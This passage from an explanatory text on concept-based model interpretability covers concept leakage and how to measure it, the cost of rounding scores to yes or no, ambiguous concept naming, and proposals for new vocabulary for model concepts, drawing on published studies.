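Leakage is information in a concept's score that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concept "has fur". All the animals have fur, so the concept is useless and the model should be right half the time. But the first part of the model gives every cat a score between 0.90 and 0.93, and every dog a score between 0.95 and 0.98. The second part learns that a score above 0.94 means "dog" and classifies every animal correctly.

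The explanation for a dog is "dog, because it has fur". The score measures fur accurately, since it is close to 1 for every furry animal. But if a user raises a cat's score from 0.92 to 1 because the cat obviously has fur, the model's answer changes to "dog".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. A model recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the model's concepts. During training, the model may learn to store information about spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

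The fur score changes when the species changes but the fur stays the same, so it violates the first condition of the name-transfer game. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables cannot leak.

### The first experiments

Researchers first found leakage in models whose two parts were trained together. Joint training rewards the first part for passing on any information that helps the second. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also happens when the parts are trained separately.

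In one experiment, researchers took images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label was always "no", so the labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether the digit was even. It was right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

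This works because the score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. The other digits lie at different distances from it, so their scores differ slightly even though they all mean "no". The scores for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict with 86% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even.

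A useful concept score is weak evidence that the concept itself matters. If a score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, its accuracy may come from the tremors or from something else about the patient that affects the score.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no meaning. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

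| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no labels | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, did better every time. With 100 of them, the model came fairly close to the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached from the pixels. PCBM-ReD's high accuracy with hundreds of phrases may have a similar cause. Parisini and colleagues expect that models that get their concept scores from CLIP also leak.

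Two other remedies failed. One adds an unlabelled variable to absorb whatever the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a task where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive. Knowing only the signs of the first two numbers allows at most 75% accuracy, but a model with only those two concepts was more than 90% accurate. When they added an unlabelled variable, it did not reliably capture the third number's sign, and the two named scores still carried information about that sign.

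The other remedy is to train the variables to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. Mahinpei and colleagues found that after this kind of training, each concept could still be predicted from the variables meant for the others.

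### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much its correct label does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here ĉ_i is the model's score for concept i, c_i is the correct label and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. In the cats and dogs example, the label "has fur" gives no information about the species and the score removes all uncertainty about it, so the result is 1, the highest possible value. A second, similar measure covers the information that one concept's score carries about the other concepts.

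Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. On artificial pictures of three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted the concepts and the answers with 100% accuracy. They then replaced all the concept scores with the correct labels. One model still got every answer right, but the accuracy of the other, which had been trained with much less weight on the concept labels, fell to about 33%. Koh and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this when correct concept scores made their model's knee grades slightly less accurate.

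Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first leakage measure and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, one of only two datasets with real images. The measure therefore helps to compare models, but even when its value is low, a doctor may not be able to correct the scores safely.

Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Giving more weight to the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

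The mismatch is worse in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues mention that one such model identified birds about equally well after its developers had removed up to 90% of the concepts. Its answers can hardly have depended much on the named concepts.

### What yes-or-no scores cost

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals that can reveal the class. The cat's 0.92 and the dog's 0.97 both become 1, so the model is back to guessing. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on two artificial datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to nearly 50% with yes-or-no scores, as it should.

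The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the list of concepts is. Parisini and colleagues trained the final stage of a model on correct yes-or-no labels, first with all the concepts and then with a large share of them removed. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% for bird species and from 99.9% to 84.0% for skin lesions. With soft scores, a model might recover some of this accuracy through leakage, but its explanations would attribute the gain to the wrong concepts. If accuracy matters more than the explanation, using a model without named concepts would be more honest.

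This check needs only the labels, so developers can run it before they build anything. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based model if even a complex final stage cannot predict the answer from the correct labels and no further concepts are available.

Rounding also discards uncertainty, because 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* proposes running the concept predictor several times with random parts of the network switched off, rounding the score each time and averaging the results. In its tests, this removed the leakage and kept useful information about uncertainty, but it brought no gain on a task with handwritten digits. The average is also a decimal again, so it could still leak the class if the scores for dogs rounded to "yes" more often than those for cats. Developers should therefore still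 measure leakage afterwards.

Rounding concept scores to yes or no does not correct a wrong name either. If the bird classifier counts 0.5 and above as "yes", it labels the hot-air balloon as having wings. Parisini and colleagues treat a model as free of leakage by definition if its yes-or-no concepts and its final stage are trained separately, but such a model can still be badly misaligned.

### When several translations fit equally well

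Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, compare interpretation with translation between languages. They call a model interpretable to a person if translating the model's answer into the person's words gives the same result as translating the model's inputs and having the person work out the answer. A translation is sound if both words apply to the same objects, so "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

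Nobody can check every possible input, since even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Checking every combination of concepts is more realistic, because ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

But more than one translation may pass the check. In an example from the paper, a model is given a picture of a zero. Its variable labelled "unum" (one) is on, and the one labelled "nulla" (zero) is off. The model still correctly answers that the number is even, and both routes agree if the translator swaps the two names. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Barbiero and colleagues point out that when several translations fit the data equally well, nobody can identify the aligned one without further information.

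A model's answers may not be enough to tell which of its variables matches which human concept. Suppose a model has two variables, A and B, and answers "bird" only when both are on. A person thinks that birds are animals with wings and feathers. The person could call A "wings" and B "feathers", or the reverse, and both namings would fit every answer. Even for a bat, which has wings but no feathers, "not a bird" is right under both. To choose between them, the person has to see which variable is on for the bat. If A is on and B is off, A matches "wings". With five variables that play the same role in the model's rule, there would be 120 possible ways to assign the names.

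Developers can supply the extra information before training, by giving each variable labelled examples of its concept, or after training, by comparing the variables with such examples. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching variables to ℓ yes-or-no concepts after training could take up to 2^ℓ examples if the variables mix the concepts, but only about ℓ if the variables are already aligned with them. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples if the variables mix them and about ten if they are aligned.

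Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, treat alignment as a problem of statistical inference. They also state explicitly that being able to predict a model's output is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. If Θ stands for the parameters that connect inputs to concepts and c for a set of correct concept labels, alignment means calculating

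$$P(\Theta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

The result is a probability for each possible setting, so it can show that the question is still open. The same reasoning works for the two ways of naming A and B. If both start at 50% and each concept comparison points to the right naming 95% of the time, one labelled bat raises the naming it supports to 95%, and a second bat that agrees raises it to 99.7%. A thousand labelled gulls and cows would leave both at 50%, because gulls have both wings and feathers and cows have neither. So it is better to label a few unusual cases than many typical ones.

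### Do people need new words?

So far, the person has always had a word for what the variable should encode. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will often lack such a word. Their premise is that a model's concepts differ from a person's, even where the two look the same. They propose inventing new words for model concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach a model.

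They give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, a single value inside a network that correlated with how positive or negative a text was. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human idea. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", reminds them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet identified. Adding the same M to "has wings" might have prompted someone to test that classifier on a balloon.

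The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts comes from chess. Earlier researchers had looked inside chess programs for ideas that players already had, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched the program AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't yet know but could learn. Hewitt and colleagues recount that Schut's team successfully taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess.

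This is good evidence that explanations can go beyond the concepts people have now. But four of the world's strongest chess players are not typical readers of explanations. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept has to be within the learner's reach, and that grandmasters were the people most likely to grasp AlphaZero's strategies. A player can also use a concept well without having a word for it. A further test would be whether one grandmaster could explain the concept to another without showing the original positions.

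Hewitt and colleagues also tested new words on a language model. They trained a vector for each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged, so that users could put the word in an ordinary request. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another made them more varied, and a third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer.

The first two words carry human concepts to the model, and only the third carries a concept from the model to people, as an explanation must. When a word changes the model's behaviour as intended, it is useful for control, but the user may still not understand what the word means to the model.

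Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a model's concepts by combining existing words, but consider this too cumbersome, like having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". Whether a new word is worth learning depends on the concept and the reader. The bird classifier's variable doesn't need one, because "wings or blue sky" describes it completely. A new word is worth learning if the description would fill a paragraph and the concept comes up every day, as it might for a chess coach. A patient who reads one explanation in a lifetime will not learn a new vocabulary for it.

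Hewitt and colleagues disagree with another objection, that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They expect the opposite, because a model that does something better than any person may well use concepts no person has. They also doubt that people will ever reason about tiny changes to an input that completely alter a model's answer. A new word may not help in such cases either. Naming the high frequencies that distinguished the fake faces would not have let anyone see those frequencies, but a plot did.

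The two positions are closer than they look, because Marconato and colleagues ask for alignment with the concepts of a particular person, and that person can learn new ones. A grandmaster who has studied AlphaZero's concept could play the name-transfer game with it by predicting whether the program's variable will be high or low for new positions. A new word should pass the same test before it appears in an explanation, because a word that fails gives the reader no information, even if it avoids a false sense of familiarity.

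Familiar words matter most for people who have to act on an explanation or challenge it. A patient can dispute "the tumour has grown", but not a high score for a concept that only the model's developers have studied. An explanation in familiar words can include an "everything else" entry, like the one for the wolf photograph, to show how much of the score those words leave out (half, in the gull example).
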